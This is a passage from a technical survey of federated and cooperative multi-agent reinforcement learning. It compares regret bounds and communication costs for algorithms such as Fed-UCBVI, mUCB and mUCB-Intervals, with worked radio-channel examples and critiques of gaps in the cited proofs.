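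*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) added lower confidence bounds to the reference method. The resulting algorithm, FedQ-EarlySettled-LowCost, can fix the reference when a value's upper and lower bounds are close together, without waiting for a preset number of visits. The table compares these algorithms for identical environments and omits logarithms from the regret. FedQ-Hoeffding and FedQ-Bernstein are the two versions from 2023, and their rates come from *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025).

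| Algorithm | Regret summed over agents | Order of communication rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedQ-Hoeffding | $\sqrt{mH^4SAT}$ | $mH^3SA\log T$ |
| FedQ-Bernstein | $\sqrt{mH^3SAT}$ | $mH^3SA\log T$ |
| FedQ-Advantage | $\sqrt{mH^2SAT}$ | $H^2SA(\log H)\log T$ if faster agents wait for slower ones, $m$ times as many otherwise |
| Fed-UCBVI | $\sqrt{mH^2SAT}$ | $HSA\log T+mHSA\log\log T$ |
| FedQ-EarlySettled-LowCost | $\sqrt{mH^2SAT}$ | $mH^3SA\log T$ |

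The best regret summed over agents, $\sqrt{mH^2SAT}$, is $\sqrt{H^3SAK/m}$ per agent. This matches the rate for fully pooled data, so only logarithmic factors and start-up terms can still be improved. Agents can therefore achieve the same leading-order regret without sharing their trajectories.

For large $T$, Fed-UCBVI uses the fewest rounds of the methods in the table, but it sends more data in each round. Each agent sends order $HSA$ numbers because it reports on every action, while agents in the Q-learning methods report only on the action that the policy chose and send order $HS$ numbers. For large $T$, Fed-UCBVI transmits order $mH^2S^2A^2\log T$ numbers in total, and FedQ-Advantage with waiting transmits order $mH^3S^2A(\log H)\log T$. Fed-UCBVI therefore needs less communication than FedQ-Advantage when there are fewer than about $H\log H$ actions. However, it needs more memory, since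 its table of transition probabilities grows with $S^2$.

The start-up terms are a serious weakness of all these guarantees. FedQ-EarlySettled-LowCost reaches its near-optimal rate once $T$ exceeds about $mSAH^{10}$. This threshold is linear in the numbers of states and actions, a clear improvement on the $mS^3A^2H^{12}$ of FedQ-Advantage, but for 16 agents with 8 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, it is still about five trillion steps per agent.

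Labbi and colleagues tested Fed-UCBVI on a grid world of exactly that size, with 20 agents and 30,000 episodes. Their bound contains a start-up term of order $H^3S^2A$, which is 256,000 here with constants set to 1. An agent's regret over that many episodes can be at most 300,000, so the bound is almost uninformative for this experiment. Regret still fell as the team grew, in the grid world and in a small random MDP, and it was well below that of FedQ-Bernstein. Pooling evidently helps with far fewer episodes than the bound needs to be informative, at least in small problems.

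For linear MDPs, the most recent result is Fed-LSVI, from Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Its synchronisation rule resembles that of Dubey and Pentland, but for each step an agent sends only a $d\times d$ matrix and a vector of length $d$. Summed regret is of order $\sqrt{md^3H^4K}$, the same as with raw trajectories. The number of rounds is at most

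$$1+2md+\frac{dH}{\log 2}\log\left(1+\frac{mK}{d}\right),$$

which is about 2,400 for 16 agents, 10 features, 10 steps and a million episodes. The amount of transmitted data now grows with $\log K$, whereas it grew with $K$ before. There may still be room for lower regret, since single-agent algorithms for linear MDPs have nearly optimal bounds that are sharper than the one on which Fed-LSVI builds.

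When the gaps are positive, federated agents achieve the larger gain from pooling that the bandit example suggested. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero gap between the best action and another one, over all states and steps. In their paper on gaps, Zhang and colleagues prove that the summed regret of FedQ-Hoeffding is at most of order

$$\frac{H^6SA\log(mSAT)}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

plus start-up terms proportional to $m$. The displayed part depends on the team size only through the logarithm, so each agent's share of it falls almost like $1/m$. If the optimal policy is essentially unique, the number of rounds improves as well: the part that grows in proportion to $\log T$ is only of order $H^2\log T$, without $m$, $S$ or $A$. Once the agents have settled on the optimal policy, the counts along its path all grow together, and one synchronisation updates them all.

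It is unclear how few rounds would be enough in the worst case. In these federated algorithms the policy changes only when the agents communicate, so each round is a batch of episodes with a fixed policy. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a single learner needs at least order $H/\log_A K+\log\log K$ batches to keep its regret at order $\sqrt K$. For 10 steps, 4 actions and a million episodes, this comes to about five, while $HSA\log_2T$ is over 7,000 in the small grid world. The factor $\log T$ in the table is probably not necessary, since some single-agent algorithms change policy only about $\log\log T$ times and a team could divide long batches among its members. CoopLSVI can use fewer rounds than the lower bound on batches because its agents update their policies between rounds.

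### When the environments differ

Real buildings, hospitals and roads are never exact copies, and then data from one agent can mislead another. Labbi and colleagues assume that each agent's next state comes from a common distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon_p$ and from a distribution of its own with probability $\varepsilon_p$. Rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_r$. All agents must follow one shared policy, and the benchmark is the best shared policy for the team's average reward. The average individual regret is then at most of order

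$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{m}}+H^3S^2A+KH\left(H\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_r\right).$$

The last term grows linearly with the number of episodes because collecting more data does not remove the difference between environments. The factor $H^2\varepsilon_p$ appears because a policy that is optimal for one agent can give another agent a return that much lower than its own optimal policy would in every episode.

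An agent that learns alone avoids this loss, so pooling can become harmful in the long run. If the shared policy loses $H^2\varepsilon_p$ per episode against an agent's own best policy, then, comparing leading terms only, pooling is better until

$$K\approx\frac{SA\,(1-1/\sqrt m)^2}{H\varepsilon_p^2}.$$

In the small grid world with 16 agents and $\varepsilon_p=0.01$, that is about 18,000 episodes. Larger differences also increase communication, because an agent can no longer infer the team's visits from its own. This adds a term of order $mHSA\log(1+\varepsilon_pK)$ to the number of communication rounds.

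In experiments by Labbi and colleagues, regret rose only slightly as the agents' environments became more different. But to simplify the computation, they measured regret in the common part of the environments rather than in each agent's actual environment. Their plots therefore omit the loss an agent suffers when the shared policy does not suit its own environment.

The linear-feature algorithms have a similar penalty. If transition probabilities and rewards differ between agents by up to $\xi$, the summed regret grows by a term of order $\xi d^2H^2mK$ for CoopLSVI and $\xi dH^2mK$ for Fed-LSVI. Liang and colleagues calculate that the penalty does not worsen the overall rate if $\xi$ is at most about $\sqrt{d/(mK)}$. With 16 agents, 10 features and a million episodes, the agents' probabilities and rewards must agree to within about 0.0008, and this tolerance shrinks as the number of episodes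 grows.

Agents can avoid a permanent penalty if they share data but keep separate policies. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) studies agents that pursue different tasks in the same MDP. Sharing information still reduces the worst-case bound on their total regret by a factor of $\sqrt m$. *Provably Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Model Transfer* (2021) compares each agent with the best policy for its own, slightly different MDP. It aims for lower total regret than $m$ agents would have if each ran a good single-agent algorithm, which is the right test of whether pooling is worthwhile.

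Dubey and Pentland also allow large differences, provided that $k$ known numbers describe each agent's environment and affect rewards and transitions linearly. The learner can then use another agent's data and correct for the difference. Summed regret is of order $(d+k)H^2\sqrt{(d+\chi)mK}$, where $\chi\le k$ is the number of independent ways in which the environments differ. The additional numbers make the regression harder, which reduces the gain from pooling. With 16 agents, 10 features and $\chi=k=5$, pooling lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 4 for identical environments. When $\chi=k$ reaches about 15, the bound is no better than if each agent had learned alone.

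## Common rewards and hidden actions: how independent learners can replicate a coordinator

Unlike the cleaning robots of the previous section, the two radios of the first section can harm one another by disagreeing, because their joint choice of channels determines the reward. Suppose both radios receive the same reward after each round, but neither sees which channel the other used. When the reward is low, radio 1 can't tell whether its channel was a bad choice or radio 2 was using it too.

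Each radio could ignore the other and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on its own two channels. Chang and colleagues simulated agents that do this in a small team game with two actions per agent, and the agents' regret grew linearly over 100,000 rounds. The reward for an action depends on the other agents' actions, which change as those agents learn, so each agent averages rewards from different situations.

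In the same simulation, regret grew only logarithmically when the agents had agreed on an algorithm beforehand and each inferred the others' actions. Regret here is the team's, measured against the best joint action or, when there are states, the best joint policy.

### Inferring the hidden actions

A central coordinator with a deterministic rule $f$ uses the record $D_t$ of all states, joint actions and rewards up to time $t$ to choose the next joint action, $a_t=f(D_t)$. If every agent is given the rule instead, each agent can compute the whole tuple $a_t$ and play its own component without the coordinator.

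This works because all agents hold the same, correct record at the start of every step. The proof is by induction.

1. At the start, the record contains only the initial state, which every agent sees.
2. Suppose that all agents hold the same correct record $D_t$. They apply the same rule to it, so they all compute the same $a_t$. Agent $i$ plays component $i$ of this tuple, so the team does play $a_t$, and every agent knows this without having seen the others act.
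3. All agents then observe the same reward $r_t$ and the same next state. Each adds these and $a_t$ to its record, so all agents hold the same correct record $D_{t+1}$.

Every average, count or confidence bound that the agents compute from this record is a shared estimate. The invariant holds in every run, whatever the rewards, because its proof does not use probability.

The rule must give a single answer even when joint actions have the same upper bound, as all of them usually do at the start of learning. The agents therefore agree to choose the tied joint action that comes first in lexicographic order, which compares the first agent's action, then the second agent's if the first is equal, and so on. For example, they choose $(1,2)$ over $(2,1)$.

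### Running mUCB on two radios

The mUCB algorithm of Chang and colleagues applies this idea to UCB. It starts with a sweep in which the agents play every joint action once in a fixed order. For the two radios the order is $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$, so radio 1 uses channel 1 twice and then channel 2 twice, while radio 2 alternates. (Lexicographic tie-breaking would give the same order on its own, since untried joint actions have an infinite index.) After $t$ rounds, a joint action with average reward $\hat\mu_a$ from $n_a$ plays has the index

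$$\eta_a=\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{4\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

Each agent finds the joint action with the highest index and plays its own part of it.

This example uses the mean rewards from the first section, which are 0.9 for $(1,2)$, 0.8 for $(2,1)$, and 0.2 when both radios use the same channel. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the sweep yields 0, 1, 1, 0, both radios compute the same four indices, and the next rounds might go as follows.

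| Round | Index of (1,1) | Index of (1,2) | Index of (2,1) | Index of (2,2) | Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.35 | (1,2) | 1 |
| 6 | 2.54 | 2.79 | 3.54 | 2.54 | (2,1) | 0 |
| 7 | 2.68 | 2.89 | 2.39 | 2.68 | (1,2) | 1 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2.61 | 2.47 | 2.79 | (1,1) | 0 |
| 9 | 2.04 | 2.67 | 2.54 | 2.88 | (2,2) | 0 |

In round 5 the two good joint actions tie, and the radios choose $(1,2)$ because it comes first in the agreed order. In rounds 8 and 9 the radios, like a coordinator running UCB, choose joint actions that put both on the same channel, because they have tried these joint actions only once and the upper bounds are still high.

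The regret analysis is therefore the single-agent one, applied to joint actions. Chang and colleagues bound the expected number of plays of a joint action with gap $\Delta_a$ by $(6+4\sqrt2)\ln T/\Delta_a^2+3$. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

$$R(T)\le 3\sum_a\Delta_a+\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{(6+4\sqrt2)\ln T}{\Delta_a}.$$

In the radio game the gaps are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. After a million rounds the bound is about 2,075, while choosing channels at random would lose 375,000. Most of the bound comes from $(2,1)$, which is hard to tell apart from the best joint action. (The paper's introduction makes the logarithmic bound conditional on known gaps, but mUCB does not take the gaps as input.)

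Regret also remains of order $\log T$ if the successive rewards of a joint action follow a Markov chain that advances only when the team plays that action. The invariant holds however the environment generates rewards, provided all agents receive the same ones.

The paper's gap-independent bound is of order $A_{\text{joint}}\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is larger than necessary. The proof treats gaps below roughly $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ as negligible, and raising this cutoff to $\sqrt{A_{\text{joint}}\log T/T}$ balances the two parts of the regret. The same algorithm then has regret of order $\sqrt{A_{\text{joint}}T\log T}$, which matches a single UCB learner with $A_{\text{joint}}$ actions. For ten agents with four actions each, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,000.

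### Adding states: mQ-learning

In an MDP the agents must also agree on the value of future states. The mQ-learning algorithm of Xu and colleagues gives each agent a full table $Q_h(x,a)$, with an entry for every step $h$, state $x$ and joint action $a$. All entries start at $H$. In state $x$, each agent finds the joint actions with the highest entry, picks the lexicographically smallest, and plays its own component. Each agent then updates the entry for that joint action with the optimistic Q-learning rule of Jin and colleagues from the first section.

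The update uses the old table, the reward, the next state and the number of visits to the entry. If these are the same for all agents before a step, their tables are the same after it, so the tables remain identical through all $KH$ steps.

The tables also equal a centralized learner's. Imagine a coordinator that runs the same Q-learning rule on joint actions, with the same starting values, bonuses and tie-breaking. In the first state it selects the same joint action as the team. Given the same reward and next state, it makes the same update, so it selects the same joint action at the next step too, and so on. Because the joint actions match, the rewards and states have the same probabilities in both systems. The single-agent regret theorem thus applies to the team without a new proof. With probability at least $1-p$, the regret is at most of order

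$$\sqrt{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}T\,\iota},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{SA_{\text{joint}}T}{p}.$$

The factors come from the optimistic bonuses. After $n$ visits to an entry, its bonus is of order $\sqrt{H^3\iota/n}$. At a given step of the episode, the learner makes $K$ visits spread over $SA_{\text{joint}}$ entries. The bonuses sum to at most order $\sqrt{H^3SA_{\text{joint}}K\iota}$, which occurs when the visits are spread evenly. An overestimate at one step also inflates the estimates for the step before it, but the learning rate limits this growth to a factor of at most $1+1/H$ per step, or at most $e$ over $H$ steps. Adding up the $H$ steps and using $T=KH$ gives the bound.

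Xu and colleagues also estimate that, in practice, two agents with three actions each, 10 states and 20 steps need about $10^5$ episodes to bring the loss per episode below 0.1. They estimate about $10^6$ episodes for four such agents.

These numbers do not follow from the paper's theorem. Even with the constant set to 1 and the logarithm left out, the theorem requires about $3\times10^{10}$ episodes for two agents and $3\times10^{11}$ for four. After $10^5$ episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode is still about 54, which exceeds the maximum reward of 20 per episode. A real team may well learn much faster than the worst case, but the paper contains no experiments to support the smaller figures. The ratio between the two estimates is sound, since going from two to four agents raises $A_{\text{joint}}$ from 9 to 81.

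### Copying any algorithm that uses common information

The same induction works for UCB, Q-learning, or any other centralized algorithm $f$ whose inputs are all common information. Kao and colleagues describe the procedure for two agents. Each agent needs to know both agents' algorithms, including tie-breaking rules, and both random seeds. Each can then compute the other's first action, add the common reward to the record, compute the other's second action, and so on. The agents may run different algorithms, as long as each can reproduce the other's.

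If both learners run the same near-optimal single-agent algorithm on joint actions, they have the same regret as that algorithm. The factor $H$ that separates mQ-learning's regret from the lower bound therefore comes from its particular Q-learning rule. Independent learners that copy UCB-Advantage reach regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SA_{\text{joint}}T}$, up to logarithms, and no coordinator can improve on this order. Hidden actions thus cause no additional regret when the learners have common states, common rewards and an agreed protocol.

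Randomized algorithms need shared randomness. If each agent occasionally explores by independently picking a random action, the others don't observe this and record the reward under a joint action that the team never played. If all agents generate their random numbers from the same seed, each can compute when the others explore and which actions they try. The rule becomes $a_t=f(D_t,\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the sequence of shared random numbers, and the same induction still holds.

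This is a special case of Nayyar and colleagues' common information approach, in which a coordinator sees only the common information and gives each agent a prescription. They prove that every strategy of this coordinated system has a counterpart in the original team with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

No coordinator needs to exist, because each agent can compute the prescriptions from the common information. If a prescription depends on earlier ones, the agent can reconstruct those too, starting from the first. When the agents have no private observations, a prescription is just an action, and the coordinator faces an ordinary centralized problem. Kao and colleagues accordingly describe mUCB as the common information approach combined with UCB.

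Nayyar and colleagues assume that the agents know the problem's rules and probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) applies the approach to learning. In its version of the shared-channel example, each of two devices sees its own buffer and, after each round, whether the other device transmitted. The coordinator can give each device one of two prescriptions, "send if you have a packet" or "stay silent". Telling both devices to stay silent is never useful, so three pairs of prescriptions remain.

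Each device runs Q-learning with these three pairs as the actions. The state in its table summarizes past prescriptions and transmissions, and both devices can compute it without knowing how often packets arrive. A shared random number generator selects the pair to try, and each device applies its prescription to its own buffer. The devices then observe the same cost and make the same update. In a simulation with arrival probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the learned strategy converged to an optimal one.

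The devices can thus learn together even though their buffers stay private, because the table never refers to the contents of a particular buffer. Agents that act on their tables while they learn must also use the same learning rates, for example by basing them on visit counts. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the final strategy can come as close to the optimum as desired, but they give no regret bound. In the channel example, the devices choose pairs at random throughout learning, which is costly while it lasts. (For linear systems, Asghari and colleagues use a related device, an auxiliary single-agent problem that each agent constructs for itself.)

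The shared estimates don't have to record everything the agents did. Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026), in *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, consider actions from a continuous range, such as a radio's transmission power. A learner can divide the range into a grid and run a bandit algorithm on the grid points. How fine the grid should be depends on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the mean reward can change. The agents don't know this constant, and if their estimates of it differed, they would build different grids and no longer choose from the same list of joint actions.

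With common rewards, the agents divide their action ranges into coarse bins and agree on an order in which to visit all combinations of bins. Each agent picks actions at random within its scheduled bin, and the others never learn which. The average reward of a combination depends only on the schedule and the common rewards, so every agent computes the same averages. All agents then use the largest difference in average reward between neighbouring combinations to derive the same estimate of the Lipschitz constant and the same fine grid, and they run mUCB on that grid.

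If each of $m$ agents chooses a point in $d$ dimensions, the regret is of order $T^{(md+1)/(md+2)}$, up to logarithms. For one-dimensional actions, this is $T^{2/3}$ with one agent, $T^{3/4}$ with two and $T^{5/6}$ with four. A single learner that chose all coordinates would have the same regret rate, so here too the increase comes from the larger joint action space, not from the hidden actions.

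### Computation and fragility

To copy a coordinator, every agent must do the coordinator's entire computation. With ten agents, four actions each, 10 states and 20 steps, the mQ-learning table has about 210 million entries. Each independent learner stores its own copy of this table, so there are ten copies instead of the one a coordinator would need. At every step, each learner also searches about a million joint actions to find its own next action.

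Regret also grows with $A_{\text{joint}}$, as it does for a coordinator. Xu and colleagues point out that their bound is the same for one agent with four actions as for two agents with two actions each. To avoid the exponential growth of $A_{\text{joint}}$ with the number of agents, a team needs additional structure in the problem, such as rewards that split into parts that each depend on only a few agents.

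Agreement also requires agents to know every detail of one another's algorithms and stay synchronized, which Kao and colleagues consider impractical where privacy matters or synchronization is difficult. They propose a leader and a follower that learn separately, for cases where one agent sees the other's action before choosing its own.

A small error, such as breaking ties differently, can have large effects. Suppose that in round 5 of the example, radio 2 breaks ties in favour of the larger tuple. It then aims for $(2,1)$ while radio 1 aims for $(1,2)$, and both end up on channel 1. Radio 1 records the reward under $(1,2)$ and radio 2 records it under $(2,1)$, although the joint action they played was $(1,1)$.

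A single wrong reward can cause the same kind of error later. Suppose that both radios use the right tie rule, but radio 2 receives the reward of round 5 as 0 instead of 1. In round 6 both still choose $(2,1)$, because its index is the highest in both tables. In round 7, radio 1 chooses $(1,2)$ as before. Radio 2 has a lower average for $(1,2)$, so $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ tie for the highest index in its table, and it chooses $(1,1)$. Both radios then use channel 1, and radio 1 lowers its estimate of the best joint action, $(1,2)$, because of a reward that came from $(1,1)$.

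mUCB has no step that would detect or repair such an error. Once the records differ, the induction fails and the regret bound no longer applies. If each agent receives its own random reward, the tables can differ from the first round, and Chang and colleagues construct a game in which mUCB then has linear regret.

### Separating the cost of learning from the cost of coordination

Agents that do not automatically receive the same data can still copy a coordinator if they exchange messages. The threshold tasks of Ledford and Regli, introduced in the first section, show what this requires. A team of $m$ agents faces $J>m$ tasks. If at least $\tau_j$ agents attempt task $j$, it yields a reward of $v_j$ with probability $p_j$. The agents know in advance only the values $v_j$ and a lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the success probabilities of tasks that the team can perform. Each agent sees only the outcome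 of the task it attempted.

The centralized baseline, C-TAC, first assumes that one agent is enough for each task. After enough consecutive failures on a task, it raises this assumed threshold by one. After the first success, it stops raising the threshold and only estimates the task's success probability. In each round, it considers the combinations of tasks that the team has enough agents for and selects the one with the highest total upper bound.

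To make it unlikely that bad luck passes for a shortage of agents, C-TAC waits for $2\ln T/\ln(1/(1-p_{\min}))$ failures, rounded up. For $p_{\min}=0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, that is 27 failures. Ledford and Regli prove that its regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{j}\frac{\min(\tau_j,m)\log T}{p_{\min}}\,\mu^*+\sum_{j:\tau_j\le m}\frac{v_j^2\log T}{\Delta_j}+J\Delta_{\max}.$$

$\mu^*$ is the mean reward per round of the best allocation of agents to tasks. $\Delta_j$ is the smallest positive gap among allocations that give task $j$ enough agents, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap overall. The first sum bounds the loss while C-TAC searches for the thresholds. The second is the usual regret from estimating rewards, and the last term covers rare estimation errors. All of this regret comes from learning, since the coordinator never has to align separate agents.

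The decentralized version, D-TAC, gives each agent a copy of the coordinator's planner and a fixed rule for assigning agents to tasks by identification number. Agents with the same estimates therefore compute the same plan, as in mUCB. But they see different outcomes, so they synchronize at regular intervals and when one of them finds evidence that changes an assumed threshold or shows that a task is feasible after all. Between synchronizations, every agent follows the last common plan even if its own data suggest a better one, so new private information does not lead agents to follow different plans.

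The second bound concerns these messages. Changes in the agents' beliefs about thresholds trigger at most order $Jm$ synchronizations, however long the team plays, because the upper and lower limits on each task's threshold can each move at most about $m$ times. The regular synchronizations are additional, and their number grows in proportion to $T$. Ledford and Regli do not bound the regret of D-TAC. Such a bound would have to account for the time agents spend with mismatched plans or outdated estimates.

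An experiment compared the algorithms using five agents, ten tasks and 10,000 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. C-TAC, which has a coordinator, had a regret of 4,500 and used 100,000 messages. D-TAC had three times the regret, 13,700, but used 23 times fewer messages, 4,303, most of them for the regular synchronizations every 50 rounds. Agents that ran UCB independently had linear regret. The difference of 9,200 between D-TAC and C-TAC is an estimate of what this team lost by coordinating less often, and applies only to this protocol and these tasks. The theorem does not cover these runs, because the agents raised an assumed threshold after just five failures. A task that succeeds half the time fails five times in a row with probability 1/32, so some of the measured regret may come from thresholds that the agents set too high.

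## Private rewards and visible actions: signalling by deviating from the plan

Suppose now that each of the two radios measures its own throughput. After every round, both see which channels they used, but each receives its own reward, drawn independently from the distribution for their joint action. Regret is again measured for the whole team. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experiment run at several sites, where every site knows the jointly chosen configuration but measures only its own outcomes.

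The radios therefore share their counts but not their average rewards. Confidence widths depend only on the counts, so the widths are shared too.

### How mUCB gets stuck

Under mUCB, each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest index. Chang and colleagues use a game with two agents and two actions each to prove that mUCB can fail when rewards are private. Each reward is uniformly distributed within 0.05 of its mean, and the joint action $(2,2)$ has a gap of 0.6. For example, suppose the mean reward is 0.80 for $(1,2)$, 0.78 for $(2,1)$, and 0.20 for $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, where both radios use the same channel.

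After the initial sweep, each radio has one sample of each joint action. Suppose radio 1 measured 0.77 for $(1,2)$ and 0.81 for $(2,1)$, while radio 2 measured 0.82 and 0.76 for the same two actions. All widths are equal, so radio 1 has its highest index at $(2,1)$ and radio 2 at $(1,2)$. Each radio plays its own part of the joint action with its highest index. That part is channel 2 for both, so the team plays $(2,2)$.

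Both radios see this and record it correctly, but only $(2,2)$ gains a sample. The other three joint actions still have one sample each, and their widths grow equally with time, so each radio's ranking of them never changes. In every later round, radio 1's highest index is at $(2,1)$ or $(2,2)$, and radio 2's is at $(1,2)$ or $(2,2)$. Both radios therefore always choose channel 2, and they play $(2,2)$ forever.

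With these means, each radio ranks $(2,1)$ above $(1,2)$ after the sweep with probability 0.32. The two radios therefore disagree with probability $2\times0.32\times0.68\approx0.44$. In half of these cases they get stuck on channel 2, and in the other half on channel 1. Expected regret is thus at least 0.26 per round, or about 26,000 after 100,000 rounds. (The proof by Chang and colleagues defines the bad event as either agent having the wrong favourite, but the argument needs both agents' favourites to clash.)

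The induction from the previous section fails at its third step, which requires all agents to add the same reward to their records. Once the records differ, the same rule no longer gives every agent the same joint action. Optimism can't correct the radios' estimates here, even over more rounds, because the team never plays the joint action that either radio ranks highest.

### Striking candidates from a common list

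In mUCB, the radios see one another deviate from what they expected and make no use of it. The mUCB-Intervals algorithm of Chang and Lu turns such a deviation into a message. Each agent keeps a confidence interval around its own average reward for each joint action $a$, with half-width

$$w_a=\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_a}},\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{T^2},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of plays and $\gamma$ scales the intervals. The intervals of different agents have different centres but equal widths. The agents then proceed as follows.

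1. Before learning, they agree on an order of all joint actions. This is their common list of candidates, and they play each candidate once.
2. They then go through the list in order, again and again. In each round, every agent compares its interval for the next candidate with its intervals for the others.
3. If an agent finds that the candidate's interval lies entirely below another one, it deliberately plays something other than its part of the candidate. Otherwise it plays its part.
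4. All agents see the joint action. If it differs from the candidate, they all strike the candidate from the list.

Chang and Lu illustrate this with two agents that have two actions each. After the first four rounds, their intervals are as follows.

| Joint action | Agent 1's interval | Agent 2's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| (1,2) | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
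| (2,1) | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| (2,2) | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.80 |

In round 5 the candidate is $(1,1)$. Agent 1's interval for $(1,1)$ ends at 0.50, below the start of its interval for $(2,1)$, so agent 1 plays action 2 instead of action 1. Agent 2 has no reason to reject $(1,1)$, so it plays action 1. The next rounds follow from the same rule, provided that the new samples do not yet separate the last two candidates.

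| Round | Candidate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint action played | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1,1) | Deviates | Plays its part | (2,1) | (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) |
| 6 | (1,2) | Deviates, since 0.60 < 0.65 | Plays its part | (2,2) | (2,1), (2,2) |
| 7 | (2,1) | Plays its part | Plays its part | (2,1) | (2,1), (2,2) |
| 8 | (2,2) | Plays its part | Plays its part | (2,2) | (2,1), (2,2) |

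From its own data alone, agent 2 would have kept all four candidates. It removes two of them because it saw agent 1 deviate. If both agents had wanted to reject $(1,1)$, both would have deviated and played $(2,2)$, which sends the same message.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The interval widths shown differ between the agents, which cannot happen in the algorithm, and real intervals are much wider after one play. With 100,000 rounds and $\gamma=0.5$, the half-width after one play is 2.4. Two joint actions whose means differ by 0.6 typically need about 64 plays each before their intervals stop overlapping.

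### Why the list is the same for everyone

An agent's rewards affect the list only through its decision to deviate, and all agents see every deviation. All agents therefore have the same list, although they build it from private estimates. Feng and colleagues prove this by induction. If all agents hold the same list and are at the same place in it, they expect the same candidate. They all see the same joint action, so they all update the list and the counts in the same way.

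The agents no longer have to agree on which joint action is best. They play from the common list rather than their own rankings, so a near tie doesn't cause a clash as it does in mUCB. If two joint actions are exactly tied, both can stay on the list, and the team alternates between them without loss.

Signalling adds little regret because each strike takes one round. The agents strike at most $A_{\text{joint}}-1$ candidates, so all deviations together add at most $(A_{\text{joint}}-1)\Delta_{\max}$ regret, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap. This bound does not grow with $T$, and it is no more than the regret the initial sweep could add.

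A weakness of the protocol is that a single agent can permanently strike a joint action. If one agent has an unlucky run of rewards, or accidentally plays the wrong action when the best joint action is next, the whole team loses that joint action.

### From intervals to regret

The regret proof first assumes that every agent's intervals contain the true means at all times. The upper end of the best joint action's interval is then at least $\mu^*$, and the lower end of any other action's interval is at most that action's mean, which is no more than $\mu^*$. So no agent ever sees the best joint action's interval lying entirely below another.

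A worse joint action with gap $\Delta_a$ leaves the list after a limited number of plays. Suppose that the best joint action has been played at least as often, so that its interval is no wider. The upper end of the worse action's interval is at most $\mu_a+2w_a$, and the lower end of the best action's is at least $\mu^*-2w_a$. Every agent therefore sees two separate intervals once $4w_a<\Delta_a$. With $\gamma=1$, this takes at most about $32\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ plays. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is then at most

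$$\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{32\ln T}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\right)+(A_{\text{joint}}-1)\Delta_{\max}$$

plus a small term for the chance that some interval misses its mean. For the radios of the previous section, with gaps of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, this comes to about 5,690 after a million rounds. Signalling accounts for at most 2.1 of that.

The original proof has a small gap in the step that compares numbers of plays. Chang and Lu assume that the best joint action is never more than one play behind any other candidate. But in their algorithm, a deviation adds a sample to whichever joint action it produces, as with $(2,1)$ in round 5. If several deviations produce the same joint action, it can get more than one play ahead of the best one. Feng and colleagues avoid this by discarding the rewards from signalling rounds and removing struck candidates only at the end of a pass through the list.

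Chang and Lu also state their bound for every $\gamma>0$, but their argument doesn't support it when $\gamma$ is too small. For rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's interval after a given number of plays misses the true mean with probability at most $2T^{-4\gamma^2}$. For $\gamma=1$ this is $2/T^4$, which remains negligible when summed over all agents, joint actions and rounds. For $\gamma=0.5$ it is $2/T$, and the sum of these bounds exceeds 1, so the argument no longer guarantees that the best joint action is protected.

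Their simulations use $\gamma=0.5$. Over 100,000 rounds with normally distributed rewards, mUCB-Intervals had lower regret than mUCB had with common rewards. Chang and Lu attribute this to the small $\gamma$, which lets the agents drop bad joint actions sooner, so the result doesn't mean that private rewards make the problem easier. They warn that too small a value can also eliminate good joint actions.

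The same method works for heavy-tailed rewards, where rare extreme values distort an ordinary average. Feng and colleagues use an average that leaves out extreme values and assume only that $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^{1+\varepsilon}$ is bounded for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The interval widths still depend only on shared counts, so the list still works. Regret is of order $\log T\sum_a\Delta_a^{-1/\varepsilon}$, which matches that of a single learner on the joint actions up to constants.

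Eliminating joint actions requires each one to be either good or bad for the whole run. In a contextual bandit, every round brings new information about each joint action, and one that is poor in one round may be the best in the next. Chang and Lu (2025) therefore give up elimination. They assume rewards are linear in features drawn at random each round, so playing any joint action improves an agent's estimate of the same unknown weights.

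### How the bound depends on the number of joint actions

Chang and Lu state a gap-independent bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. Earlier in the paper, $K$ is the number of actions per agent, so $m$ agents have $K^m$ joint actions. The bound cannot hold with that meaning, because even a coordinator with one reward per round has regret of order $\sqrt{K^mT}$ in the worst case. In parts of the proof, $K$ instead counts joint actions.

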